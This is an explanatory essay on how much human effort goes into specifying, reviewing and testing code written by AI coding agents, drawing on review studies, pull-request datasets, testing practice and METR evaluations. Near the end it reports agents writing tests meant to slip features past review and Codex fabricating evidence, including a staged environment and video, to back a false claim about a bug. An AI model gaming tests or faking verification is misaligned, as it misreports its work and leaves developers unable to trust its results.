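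This is a good reply to Gonzalez when the software is as conventional as a login page. The human effort then depends on how many decisions are specific to the project, and even a large program may have few of them.

The agent fills the gaps in a short request without telling the developer, whether or not its assumptions are good. *The Next Turn of the Spiral* uses the request "encrypt the user's password" as an example. The model will choose an algorithm and a way to manage the keys based on its training data, and online tutorials contain plenty of insecure examples. The developer sees working code whether or not those choices are secure. An agent with better training would make fewer such errors, since good practice in this area is well documented.

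Better training helps less with choices that are arbitrary but binding. *Spec driven development doesn't work if you're too confused* mentions field names and data exchange formats. One program may call a customer's number "id" and another "customer_id", and both names are fine until the programs have to work together. If a specification doesn't fix these choices, two agents following it will build incompatible programs. An agent can copy the names from existing code it can access, but otherwise somebody has to provide them.

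### Specifying by looking at drafts

People often can't write a complete specification beforehand because they don't yet know what they want. Andrew Ng, who teaches and writes about AI, describes a workaround in *Make All Your Tokens (and Your Brainwork) Count*. For a new prototype, Ng writes what he calls an inferior design document in ten minutes instead of spending an hour on it. He lets an agent build from it for about twenty minutes and examines the result. He then corrects the specification and repeats the process, throwing away all the code if necessary. Many of his first versions had confusing screens, which he could not have foreseen by thinking longer at the start.

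Brooks recommended prototypes for the same reason. Brooker's *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall* likewise treats discovering requirements as one purpose of development. On this view, Gonzalez demands too much of the first document. If an agent's first attempt is wrong, the person learns something about the specification, and the next version can be better.

The method saves time, but less than the ten minutes suggest. Three rounds in Ng's style would take half an hour of writing, plus the time to try out three drafts, so some of the effort moves from planning to checking. The method also finds only faults that people notice. A confusing screen is obvious, but a reset link that works twice looks normal in a demonstration. Brooker concedes that it may not be clear that the current answer is wrong, and recommends more exact notations for such cases, including the formal specifications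 that mathematical proof requires. Ng still plans large systems carefully, because a choice of database is hard to reverse.

### Letting the agent ask

An agent can also do part of the specifying. *Spec-first agentic development*, by the toolmaker spec-first.dev, demonstrates this with a user who asks for a small to-do list app. The agent looks at the existing files, asks whether the items should remain after the page reloads, and then drafts a specification. A second agent, which has not seen the conversation, reviews the draft, removes a drag-to-reorder feature that nobody requested, and adds a rule against empty titles.

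Answering a question is much easier than thinking of it. The developer who forgot to mention single-use links could have confirmed the rule in a second if asked. Breunig applies the same idea after the coding is done, using a tool called Plumb. It extracts the decisions that the agent and its user made and blocks the change until the user has approved, edited or rejected them.

Tools that help write specifications save some writing, but people still have to review what they produce. O'Reilly's guide proposes that one agent draft the smallest safe specification, with its assumptions and open questions, and that another look for contradictions and for ways to satisfy the text while defeating its purpose. Even after that check, a person has to judge the result. Gonzalez thinks an AI wrote parts of the Symphony specification and describes those parts as a collection of sentences without coherence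 or purpose. A long draft of that kind could take more effort to check than a short one takes to write. Breunig admits that a quick fix can generate five decisions to review, and suggests showing users only those that are vague or contradict earlier ones.

### An experiment with specification-driven development

Several companies have centered their work with agents on written specifications. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) describes the method as writing a specification before writing code with AI, but notes that the term's meaning was still changing. GitHub's Spec Kit gives teams templates for the desired behavior, the technical plan and the list of tasks, and agents then work from these files (Liberty, 2026, *GitHub Spec Kit*). *Engineering the Frontier Firm* (Orint and Hirning, 2026) describes Microsoft's own use of the approach.

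InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* reports an experiment on whether a specification helps people check AI-generated code. Five developers with three to ten years of experience each reviewed two AI-generated banking services. For one, they had an approved specification and design documents, which listed twenty rules such as never creating or destroying money in a transfer. For the other, they had only the code and a description of its public functions. The experimenter varied which service came with the specification. The reviewers worked alone and could not run the code or use AI. One service broke the rules in eleven places and the other in ten.

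| Average per review | With specification | Code only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deviations found | 52.5% | 51.8% |
| Findings tied to a specific rule | 81% | 0% |
| Time | 48 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

The specification did not help reviewers find more deviations, and it added almost 22 minutes to the review. Each deviation found took about 8.6 minutes with the specification and 4.9 without it. But reviewers with the specification could say which rule the code had broken, while those without it repeatedly said they couldn't tell whether a behavior was intended. The table shows zero for them because they had no written rules to cite. Ninety reviews by AI models followed the same pattern, and the models found about 38% of deviations whether or not they had the specification.

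In the experiment, the specification increased the checking time, even before counting the hours spent writing it. This counts against O'Reilly's suggestion that more work on the specification reduces the checking later. However, five reviewers and two small services are too few for a firm conclusion. The reviewers also could not run any tests. Tests might have saved them some of the work of going through the list, though the experimenter's own test suite missed real defects that the reviewers found by reading.

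Separate trials tested whether specifications help the models that write the code. On the banking task, a weak model passed 23.8% of the checks whether or not the single prompt asked for a specification along with the code. When the model wrote the specification first and then implemented it in a fresh step, it passed 45%. But that comparison used four runs, and the second pass might have helped by itself.

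On simple functions, two strong models' scores rose from 59% to 92% when they wrote a specification first. They reached 95% when they reasoned about unusual cases first instead, so the gain probably came from the extra thought. On the banking task, a specification raised the weaker model's score by about 21 points and raised the score of a strong model that already did very well by about two. A team using the strong model would need another reason to write the full set of documents, such as a regulator who wants to know which rule each piece of code should follow.

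## Is checking a program easier than writing it, and how long does review take?

The five reviewers in the banking experiment spent less than an hour on each service, on average, and missed nearly half of the faults. How much longer they would have needed depends on what they had to establish, because it is easy to see that a program gave the right answer once but much harder to establish that it always will.

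### One answer or every answer

Checking an answer often takes far less work than finding it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of someone who multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asks for the primes back. Nobody can recover them in practice, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second. The gap is smaller for finding a single 1,000-digit prime, where the usual method is to test random numbers until one is prime. About one in 2,300 numbers of that size is prime, so finding one takes many tests, while checking one takes a single test.

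A commenter in the Lobsters discussion of Gonzalez's post pointed out that checking a program that generates primes is a different task. The program is correct only if every number it can produce is prime. For example, a program that returns *n*² + *n* + 41 for each whole number *n*, starting from 0, produces forty primes in a row, from 41 to 1,601. Its next output is 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

Someone who tested the program forty times would have found no fault. Testing every input is rarely possible, since even a function that takes two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need almost 600 years. Reasoning about the code can be much quicker. When *n* is 41, all three terms of the formula are multiples of 41, so their sum can't be prime.

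A programmer can sometimes avoid the harder question by having the program test each number before returning it. Users can then trust the output as long as the test is right, however the program chose its candidates, and a reviewer only has to examine the test.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

No tool can answer such questions for every program, as Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem concerns what programs do when they run, such as always returning a prime, rather than how their text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

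The proof uses Alan Turing's earlier result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program returns a prime. To find out whether a program *A* stops on a given input, someone could write a small program that runs *A* on that input, ignores the result, and then returns 7. The small program returns a prime if *A* stops, and returns nothing if *A* runs forever. The tool could therefore be used to decide whether any program stops on any input, which Turing showed no algorithm can do.

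The theorem does not prevent anyone from checking a particular program. For example, a program whose only instruction is to return 7 clearly returns a prime. Programmers can also write in a restricted style that a tool can analyze, or add notes that help the tool prove the code correct. Other tools reject every program that has a certain kind of fault, but also reject some good ones. The theorem rules out an automatic checker that works for every program, but it doesn't imply that checking takes a person longer than writing, and a team can't use it to estimate how many hours a password reset will take to review.

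### Which programs are easier to check than to write?

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that many tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a website like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Wei says other code is harder to check, and that following someone else's data-processing program and confirming that it works can take as long as writing one. With a thorough set of test cases prepared in advance, however, a person can quickly check any number of attempted solutions.

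The Instagram example depends on what "works" means. A visitor can see that photos load and comments appear, but not whether a stranger could read private messages or whether the site would stay up during a sudden rush of users. Alger's password reset passed the same kind of inspection despite its faulty link.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that verification is not generally easier than generation. For example, writing a program that stops is trivial, but no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program stops. Wentworth argues that people think checking is easier because they have in mind problems such as sudoku, whose solutions are easy to check. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces many disagreements with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to this question. If verification is generally easy, delegating work is broadly viable,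 but Wentworth doubts that it is.

The halting example compares writing any program the writer likes with checking a program that somebody else chose. A reviewer is in a similar position, because the agent chooses the code. But if the code is too tangled to check, the reviewer can send it back and ask for a plainer version, which takes little human effort when an agent does the rewriting.

A specific fault is also usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. The fault in Alger's feature becomes obvious when a colleague says "click the link twice." Showing that no such faults remain is much harder, and it is closer to what the person approving the change needs to know. Wei's argument therefore applies to code that people can judge by a few visible results, and Wentworth's to code that has to be correct in cases nobody will see.

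| Kind of code | What has to be right | Checking compared with writing |
|---|---|---|
| A script that solves one puzzle | A single answer | Much less work |
| The layout of a web page | What users see on a few kinds of screen | Less work |
| A script that cleans and combines data | Every step, because a wrong total can look plausible | About as much work |
| Logins, payments and permissions | Behavior on every input, including an attacker's | Possibly more work |

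One feature can belong in several rows. In the password reset, a developer can check the form by looking at it, but has to reason about the secret code in the link.

### How fast can people review code?

Programmers reviewed each other's code long before coding agents existed. In 1976, Michael Fagan of IBM described formal inspections, in which members of a small group prepare separately and then go through the code together in a meeting. Most teams now use a lighter process, in which one or two colleagues read a proposed change on their own.

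The best-known figures on the speed of this lighter kind of review come from a study at Cisco. SmartBear, which sells code review software, analyzed the data, and Jason Cohen published the results in 2006. The study covered 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code, according to SmartBear's case study *Cisco achieves efficient, scalable distributed code reviews with SmartBear Collaborator*. That is an average of 1,280 lines per review, though a few very large changes may have raised it.

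AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that the number of defects found per thousand lines fell sharply once a change was longer than 200 lines and was close to zero above 400. Engineers got the best results when they read about 300 lines an hour or less, and they became much less effective after about an hour, according to a book review in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. When they read faster than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases.

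Based on these figures, a careful pace seems to be roughly 200 to 400 lines an hour. At that pace, a 1,000-line change would take 2.5 to 5 hours to review, or two to five sittings if reviewers need a break after 60 to 90 minutes. The three hours of checking in the invented password-reset example would cover 600 to 1,200 lines.

Dr. Dobb's also gives an expected rate of about 15 defects found per hour. At 300 lines an hour, that would be one defect every 20 lines, so the count probably includes many small faults as well as serious bugs.

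The Cisco figures do not prove that reading code more slowly helps people find more defects, because nobody randomly assigned reviewers a reading speed or a size of change. Developers may skim code because it is simple, and a large change may contain long stretches of routine code with few defects. SmartBear also had an interest in promoting its style of review. Still, people plausibly overlook more when they hurry or get tired.

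### Understanding is the hard part

Finding bugs is only part of what reviewers do. In 2013, Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied code review at Microsoft and found that it also spreads knowledge, keeps colleagues aware of each other's work and brings up alternative solutions. They also found that reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change. Mäntylä and Lassenius reported in 2009 that most of the defects reviewers found made code harder to understand or change but did not affect what users would see. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) summarizes both studies along with other research on human review.

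Reviewers understand a change better when they know the surrounding code. Studies that Farrag cites found that the share of useful comments rises during a reviewer's first year and falls as a change touches more files, and that parts of a program tend to have more defects after release if their reviewers lacked expertise in them. A fixed number of lines per hour is therefore only a rough guide to review time, because a newcomer may need an afternoon to check a change that someone who wrote the neighboring code last month may check in minutes.

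Farrag also measured how often reviewers bring in knowledge from outside the change. In 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests, 6.5% named an existing function, file or other item that the change had not touched. One reviewer suggested featuring a function already defined elsewhere in the project. The true share is probably higher, because Farrag's automatic method misses many references. The odds of a comment naming such an item were 35% higher for each tenfold increase in the project's number of code files. Human pull requests in the same projects showed a similar pattern, so project size seems to be the main reason.

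This matters for reading (c), the claim that human effort grows in proportion to the task. If people read every line at a steady pace, checking time is proportional to the length of the change. In a bigger codebase, they may also have to look at more code outside the change.

### What happens to agents' pull requests?

The older studies all concern code that people wrote. The main source of evidence on agents is AIDev, a dataset of GitHub pull requests. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) collected 456,535 pull requests by five agents and compared 7,122 of them, all from popular projects, with 6,628 pull requests by people in the same projects.

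| Author of the change | Share merged | Median time until merged | Median time until rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 3.9 hours | 27.6 hours |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 0.3 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 6.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 2.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Devin | 48.9% | 2.2 hours | 93.9 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 17.2 hours | 4.6 hours |

Merging a pull request adds its changes to the main codebase. The agents are versions from the first half of 2025, far weaker than today's, so their merge rates are out of date. The times still show how hard such data are to interpret, because they run from the opening of the pull request to its closing, including any hours when nobody was looking at it. Codex's time may be only 18 minutes because its changes were easy to check, because the person who requested them had already checked them, or because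 nobody checked them carefully. Li and colleagues raise the possibility of superficial review. In their data, 58% of agents' pull requests and 75% of human ones had no recorded review.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code to matched pull requests that the same developers submitted to the same projects without it.

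| Median or share | With Claude Code | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Time until merged | 1.23 hours | 1.04 hours |
| Merged without revision | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Lines added | 48 | 24 |
| Words in the description | 355 | 56 |

Neither merging times nor the size of later revisions differed by a statistically significant amount. If agents' code had been far more work to check, one might expect longer delays or more rewriting, but nobody measured how long the reviewers spent reading. The sample also reflects what developers chose to delegate, which included more tests, documentation and tidying of existing code.

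At 200 to 400 lines an hour, reading 48 new lines takes about 7 to 14 minutes. That is little work for one change, but agents produce many changes. Li and colleagues describe a developer who submitted 164 agent-written pull requests in three days, after submitting 176 without agents over three years. If each of those 164 had added 48 lines, reading them all at that pace would have taken 20 to 39 hours.

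### Does a rejection mean the code was wrong?

Many rejections have little to do with the quality of the code. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, used a larger set of 33,596 agents' pull requests, of which maintainers had merged 71%. They classified 562 that had not been merged:

- 228 received no meaningful human attention
- 142 duplicated work in another pull request
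- 99 failed automatic builds or tests
- 19 contained an incorrect implementation that a reviewer pointed out

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 353 rejected pull requests in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* There was clear evidence that the agent had failed in 36%, reasons related to the project's workflow in 31%, and no visible reason in the rest. Reviewers had asked for changes or made their own in only 15% of 364 merged pull requests.

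The merge rate thus doesn't show how long people spent finding faults or how carefully they checked. The pull requests that nobody looked at took almost no checking effort but also delivered nothing. Counting only successful changes would leave out the time people spent on the unsuccessful ones.

Maintainers seem to spend longer reviewing some agents' changes because something is wrong with them. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.7% higher odds of merging for human pull requests, but 2.8% lower odds for agents'. Reviewers may comment more on a person's change when it interests them, and more on an agent's when it needs correcting.

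### How much extra time do reviewers spend?

Few studies measure how long people spend reviewing AI-written code, rather than how long the code waits for approval. In late 2024, Meta ran a randomized trial of a tool that drafts fixes in response to reviewers' comments. According to *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviewers who could see these fixes spent 5.5% longer looking at the change, because they felt responsible for checking the fix as well. Meta then hid the fixes from reviewers unless they chose to open them, and a follow-up trial found no increase in review time. The AI wrote only small patches in these trials, so we can't infer from them how long people need to review a whole feature.

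*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found 11.8% more rounds of discussion between people for AI-generated code than for human-written code. If each round took the same time, the extra effort would be modest, far less than the doubled checking time in the example of reading (a).

People can also respond to the extra work by reviewing less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research and development. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, roughly the same share as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, though this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. For developers who ran fleets of agents, the rate was below 30%. Hours saved this way are evidence against reading (a) only if the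 code is just as good.

### What engineers report about review

In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 45% named code review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, produced the survey. The sponsor was CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review and so benefits when companies worry about this bottleneck. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports these answers:

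| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Pull requests have grown in size since adopting AI tools | 67% |
| Each developer opens at least 25% more pull requests | 50% |
| Review cycles have become slower | 38% |
| Review cycles have become faster | 25% |
| Developers manually review most or all AI-generated code | 82% |
| Very confident of understanding AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones | 26% |

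The answers about understanding are more worrying than those about speed. Most respondents (58%) said they understand the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system. "Manual review" can therefore mean anything from careful reading to a quick look at the test results.

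A review bottleneck can arise even if each line takes no longer to check. If a developer opens 25% more pull requests and each is 25% longer, colleagues have 56% more lines to read, which takes 56% more time at the same pace. Supporting reading (a) would require evidence that checking a comparable feature takes more hours, which the survey didn't collect.

### Why checking someone else's code takes longer

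Writing code by hand gives a developer much of the understanding that Naur called the theory of the program. When an agent writes the code, anyone who needs that understanding has to get it by reading the code afterwards. An essay on the website of htmx, a tool for building web pages, argues that for this reason understanding code now takes more effort, even though creating it takes less.

Colleagues have always had to review code they did not write, so delegation doesn't automatically make their part harder. It changes more for the developer who would have written the code. In the past, a change needed one careful reading by someone who hadn't written it. If the developer now delegates the code but still wants to understand it before passing it on, it needs two. For a 1,000-line change at 300 lines an hour, the second reading adds more than three hours. This is one way checking can use up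 much of the time saved on writing, as reading (a) requires. The developer can avoid the extra reading by trusting the agent or relying on the colleague, but then fewer people understand the change.

Agents can give reviewers more to read by writing more code than necessary. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, found that agents' patches for the SWE-bench problems were consistently longer than the reference solutions, even when the agents had high success rates. On real projects, the evidence is mixed. Watanabe and colleagues found that developers added twice as many lines when they used Claude Code, but *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found, in a much larger sample, that agents' changes were smaller than human ones.

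A hasty review can also create work later. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what practitioners write about the subject, uses the term "comprehension debt" for understanding that a team skips now but will need when it next changes the code. If the practitioners are right, some of the effort saved on checking is spent later on maintenance.

### Small changes

Reviewers complain about the size of pull requests more than almost anything else. One maintainer quoted by Ehsani and colleagues wrote, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs." Larger pull requests from agents are also more likely to conflict with other people's edits, according to *AgenticFlict* (2026).

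Splitting a change does not necessarily reduce the reading time, though. At a steady pace, ten changes of 100 lines take the same 2.5 to 5 hours as one of 1,000. But reviewers will probably find more problems, because they stay alert and can keep each whole change in mind. They may also catch a mistaken approach in the first 100 lines, before the agent has written the other 900.

Some changes are hard to split. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes an enormous pull request at Google's Office of the CTO that no single reviewer could grasp. When the team divided it, they couldn't merge the first part without the second, which needed the third, which was waiting for a reviewer in another time zone. By the end of the week the main codebase was broken. Splitting works best when someone plans the pieces before the agent starts, which moves some of the effort from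 checking to planning.

Very small requests can also cause trouble. Boonstra found that developers who constantly had to approve them began to click "Approve" by reflex.

### Explanations and demonstrations

An explanation can spare reviewers from reconstructing what a change is for. In the Cisco study, changes whose authors had annotated the code before review had fewer defects. Dr. Dobb's suggests that explaining the code made the authors think harder and find their own mistakes. An agent may not get this benefit from writing explanations. The effect is uncertain even for people, since careful developers may be more likely to annotate.

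The Claude Code pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues studied had descriptions six times as long as those of human pull requests, yet maintainers merged them no faster. A more selective summary may be more useful. Boonstra's team attaches an AI-generated guide to each pull request, listing what changes, what might break and how risky the change is, so reviewers know where to concentrate. But if the agent misunderstood the request, its guide may repeat the mistake, and reviewers who read only the parts it flags could miss the problem.

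Wang and colleagues recommend visual previews and interactive summaries, which also help people who can't read code. These tools work well for anything a person can judge by looking, such as a confusing screen, which takes seconds to notice in a preview but could take an hour to find in the code. But a preview shows only the cases that someone thinks to try.

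## How much of the checking can automated tests take over?

Unlike a person looking at a preview, a computer can try millions of cases unattended, but it needs a test oracle, which is a way to tell which results are wrong. How much checking a team can hand over to tests depends mostly on where the oracle comes from.

### Three ways to test a password reset

The simplest automated test is an example test, in which a developer picks one input and writes down the result it should produce. For Alger's password reset, the test could request a link, use it to set a new password, open the same link again, and check that the site refuses it. That takes a few lines of code and would have caught the fault, but only if somebody had thought of opening the link twice.

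In randomized testing, or fuzzing, a program picks the inputs. It might submit ten thousand new passwords, some empty, some a million characters long and some made of emoji. Nobody has written down the right response to each, so a basic fuzzer looks only for results that would be wrong whatever the input, such as a crash. When a link on Alger's site worked twice, the site didn't crash, so a basic fuzzer would have reported nothing.

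Property-based testing combines random inputs with a rule that must hold for all of them, such as "no link changes a password more than once." The test program generates long sequences of actions and checks the rule after every step. One sequence might request two links, use the second, wait an hour and try the first. One sentence from a person can serve as the oracle for any number of cases. Somebody still has to design the inputs well, because a program that only opens links it has not used before can run a million sequences without finding Alger's fault.

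A machine can check the rule about links, but the site's owner has to decide whether a reset should log the user out on other devices. A site could pass every test above whether it does this or not. Once the owner has chosen, a test can enforce the choice. Other requirements are hard to turn into rules even after somebody has decided what they want. If the email has to be clear to a customer who is already annoyed, a person probably has to read it.

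Even a good rule covers only the inputs that the computer tries, whereas a mathematical proof can cover all of them.

### A chip company without code review

*Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (Luu, 2026) makes the strongest case for replacing human review with tests. Luu spent the first decade of a programming career at Centaur, a small company that designed Intel-compatible processors.

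When Luu left in 2013, Centaur had roughly 20 logic designers, 20 test engineers and 1,000 machines that generated and ran tests around the clock. Engineers did not review each other's code by default, and they wrote almost no tests by hand. About 80% of the machines ran newly generated tests, while the rest repeated old ones, including every test that had ever led to a fix. One pass through the old tests took three months, so engineers ran a ten-minute selection of them before adding a change. One or two people sorted through new failures, rejected false alarms and fixed the test generator when it had caused them.

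According to Luu, Centaur shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. A group of engineers once read all the code as an experiment, and Luu recalls that they found only a few bugs. Luu concedes that more practiced reviewers would have found more, but says that even the best reviewers find far fewer bugs per hour than a typical Centaur test engineer did.

These are one engineer's recollections, and Centaur had an advantage that most software teams lack. A processor compatible with Intel's must produce the same results from the same instructions, so much of the oracle existed before the design began. Luu disputes that the method suits only hardware, and reports that it has since worked on every kind of software that somebody said was unsuitable. The post doesn't describe those trials in detail.

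Centaur's quality took a lot of checking. Half of these engineers were testers, and the whole staff spent perhaps a tenth of its time in a "freeze", looking for bugs instead of adding features. Luu therefore puts testing at roughly 55% of the effort, which is the testers' 50% plus a tenth of the designers' 50%. Brooks found that conventional projects spent a similar share, half of their schedule, on testing. If agents had taken over all the other work and left the testing as it was, total effort would have fallen by 45%, a 1.8-fold gain in productivity.

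So Centaur is good evidence that a team can stop reading code, but not that it can check its work in fewer hours. Luu argues, though, that the method mattered more than the hours. Luu estimates that a typical software company that moved 55% of its effort into testing might only halve its bug rate, and would still ship far more bugs than Centaur did. If Luu is right, a team content with ordinary quality could use Centaur's methods and spend much less time on testing.

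Agents make such tests easier to build, but the agents need a lot of direction. As of June 2026, Luu found that an agent asked to write a fuzzer would uncover real, often serious bugs in most projects within minutes. But these fuzzers missed basic cases that a person would have covered even in a hurry. When Luu told agents how to vary the inputs, they combined the variations badly unless the instructions were quite specific.

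Agents' ordinary tests were no better. People who care about testing rated them between worthless and marginally useful. Em Chu, a compiler engineer whom Luu quotes, says agents seem to aim for tests "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review." Luu has also tried having agents improve the tests in a continuous loop, but has not found a way to do it without feedback from a person or from problems in the released product. At Luu's current employer, agents turn customers' support requests into bug fixes and try to add tests that would catch the same bug again, but a person still reviews every fix.

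### When a reference program exists

Teams save much of the work of making an oracle if a program that gives the right answers already exists. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project at Anthropic in early 2026 that relied on such a program. Sixteen agents wrote a compiler for the programming language C in nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, for just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three kinds of processor. A person reading 200 to 400 lines an hour would need 250 to 500 hours to read it.

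Carlini put most of the human effort into the agents' surroundings, finding good compiler test suites, writing scripts that built open-source programs with the new compiler, and adding tests for mistakes the agents kept making. Carlini warns that the tests must be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes.

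With hundreds of separate tests, each agent could work on a different failure. But compiling the Linux kernel is one big task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' work. Carlini therefore used GCC, an established C compiler, as the oracle. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files compiled with the new compiler. If it failed, the script could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again to narrow down the cause. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

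The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most test suites, yet it could not replace GCC. Even with all optimization switched off, GCC produces more efficient programs. The compiler also fails to build some projects, and it has to call GCC for one stage of booting Linux on an ordinary PC. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limitations without fully succeeding. The post doesn't give the total human hours, though Carlini says the $20,000 was a fraction of what it would have cost to write the compiler personally.

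Programmers can check a port, which moves a program to another language or machine, against the original program. *Can agentic coding raise the quality bar?* describes having agents move small pieces of C code to Rust, a language designed to prevent many memory errors. An agent can do each piece easily, and a tool that looks for hidden errors in Rust code can then cover more of the program. In Quesma's *I recompiled an old game from WinXP and PowerPC binaries*, someone with no experience of this work ported a puzzle game to newer Macs and web browsers. They chose a small game to have a reasonable chance of success. A person can judge such a port by playing it next to the original.

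Old business software is harder to use as a reference, because a running program can serve as an oracle only for behavior that somebody can observe. *From Black Box to Blueprint* describes a system whose screens showed only the last step of complex logic connected to several other systems. Hardly anyone remembered the business rules, and earlier attempts to modernize the system had failed. The team set out to recover a detailed specification before anyone built the replacement.

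### Rebuilding video games

Hobbyists who reconstruct the source code of old video games have an unusually exact test for their work. Players receive a game as machine code, without the source code its programmers wrote. FanGamesDB's *How a game gets decompiled* (2026) explains that hobbyists write new source code for one function at a time and compile it with the original studio's compiler. If the output matches the original byte for byte, the function is finished, and nobody has to debate whether it is correct. Before they can use this test, people have to identify the compiler and its settings and split the game into pieces that they can replace one by one.

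These projects now progress much faster. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that a moderately sized game used to take several volunteers years. In October 2026, decomp.dev, a website that tracked such projects, announced it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes the speed both to AI and to having an answer to check against.

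In *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, Heumann (2026) describes working on a popular shooter for three months with agents and help from other hobbyists. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* and reports that 83% of its functions now match the original.

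People working on these games still do a lot of setup. Heumann's post is mostly about how to organize the agents and their infrastructure. *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?* presents a purpose-built system that collects the definitions a function depends on, compiles the model's attempt and compares the result with the original. *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* covers the reconstruction of 51% of a 2001 Game Boy Advance game. A person first set goals for that project, such as letting several agents work in parallel, and chose a tool to extract the machine code.

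The administrator of decomp.dev also credits "the right guidance, human input, and code reviews" for the speedup, and complains that opportunists rush out barely functional versions of games that others are still reconstructing. Matching the original machine code doesn't guarantee readable source code, because names and comments generally don't affect the machine code.

In the compiler project, the ports and the games, the existing program reduced the work of planning as well as checking, because it already showed much of what the new code should do. A team that adds something new to its product has no such program to copy.

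### Code that passes its tests but isn't good enough

Tests cover only part of what maintainers want from a change to existing software. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. It passed tests written by the projects' own developers, which it had not seen, in 38% of attempts. METR read 15 of its solutions and found none ready to merge.

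Four of those 15 had passed the developers' tests. All four included too few tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or similar rules, and one still got the core function wrong. METR estimated, very roughly, that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each one. Developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to do these tasks by hand. On those figures, a passing solution would save about two thirds of the work, minus any extra review time.

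In a later study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026), four maintainers from three software projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 tasks. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a selection of SWE-bench problems that people had screened for quality. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the benchmark runs two sets of tests on each solution. One set should start passing once the problem is fixed, and the other should continue to pass.

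The maintainers did not know which pull requests came from AI. They also reviewed human solutions that their projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for that acceptance rate, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Across five models, the average success rate was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgment than by the tests. The maintainers rejected some solutions over style or project standards, but rejected others because they broke other code or did not solve the problem.

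The gap is probably smaller now, since the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The agents had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without their projects' usual automatic checks.

Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI notes that tests from a pull request may accept only the solution their author had in mind. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed solutions that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

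Some aspects of quality go unmeasured because nobody has written a test for them. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model (2026)* examined Qwen Code, a coding agent with more than 300 tests. Several releases that were less effective or less efficient than earlier versions still passed their tests, because no test measured how many tasks the agent solved or how many tokens it used.

### When the agent writes the tests

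If an agent misunderstands a request, its tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding, as Alger pointed out. Luu describes a worse case from mid-2025. Asked which change had introduced a bug, Codex named several that could not be responsible, then a plausible one that it reported confirming with a test. It also produced a convincing video of the feature working before that change and failing after it. When Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand, it turned out that Codex had fabricated the evidence by building an artificial environment in which the feature would fail.

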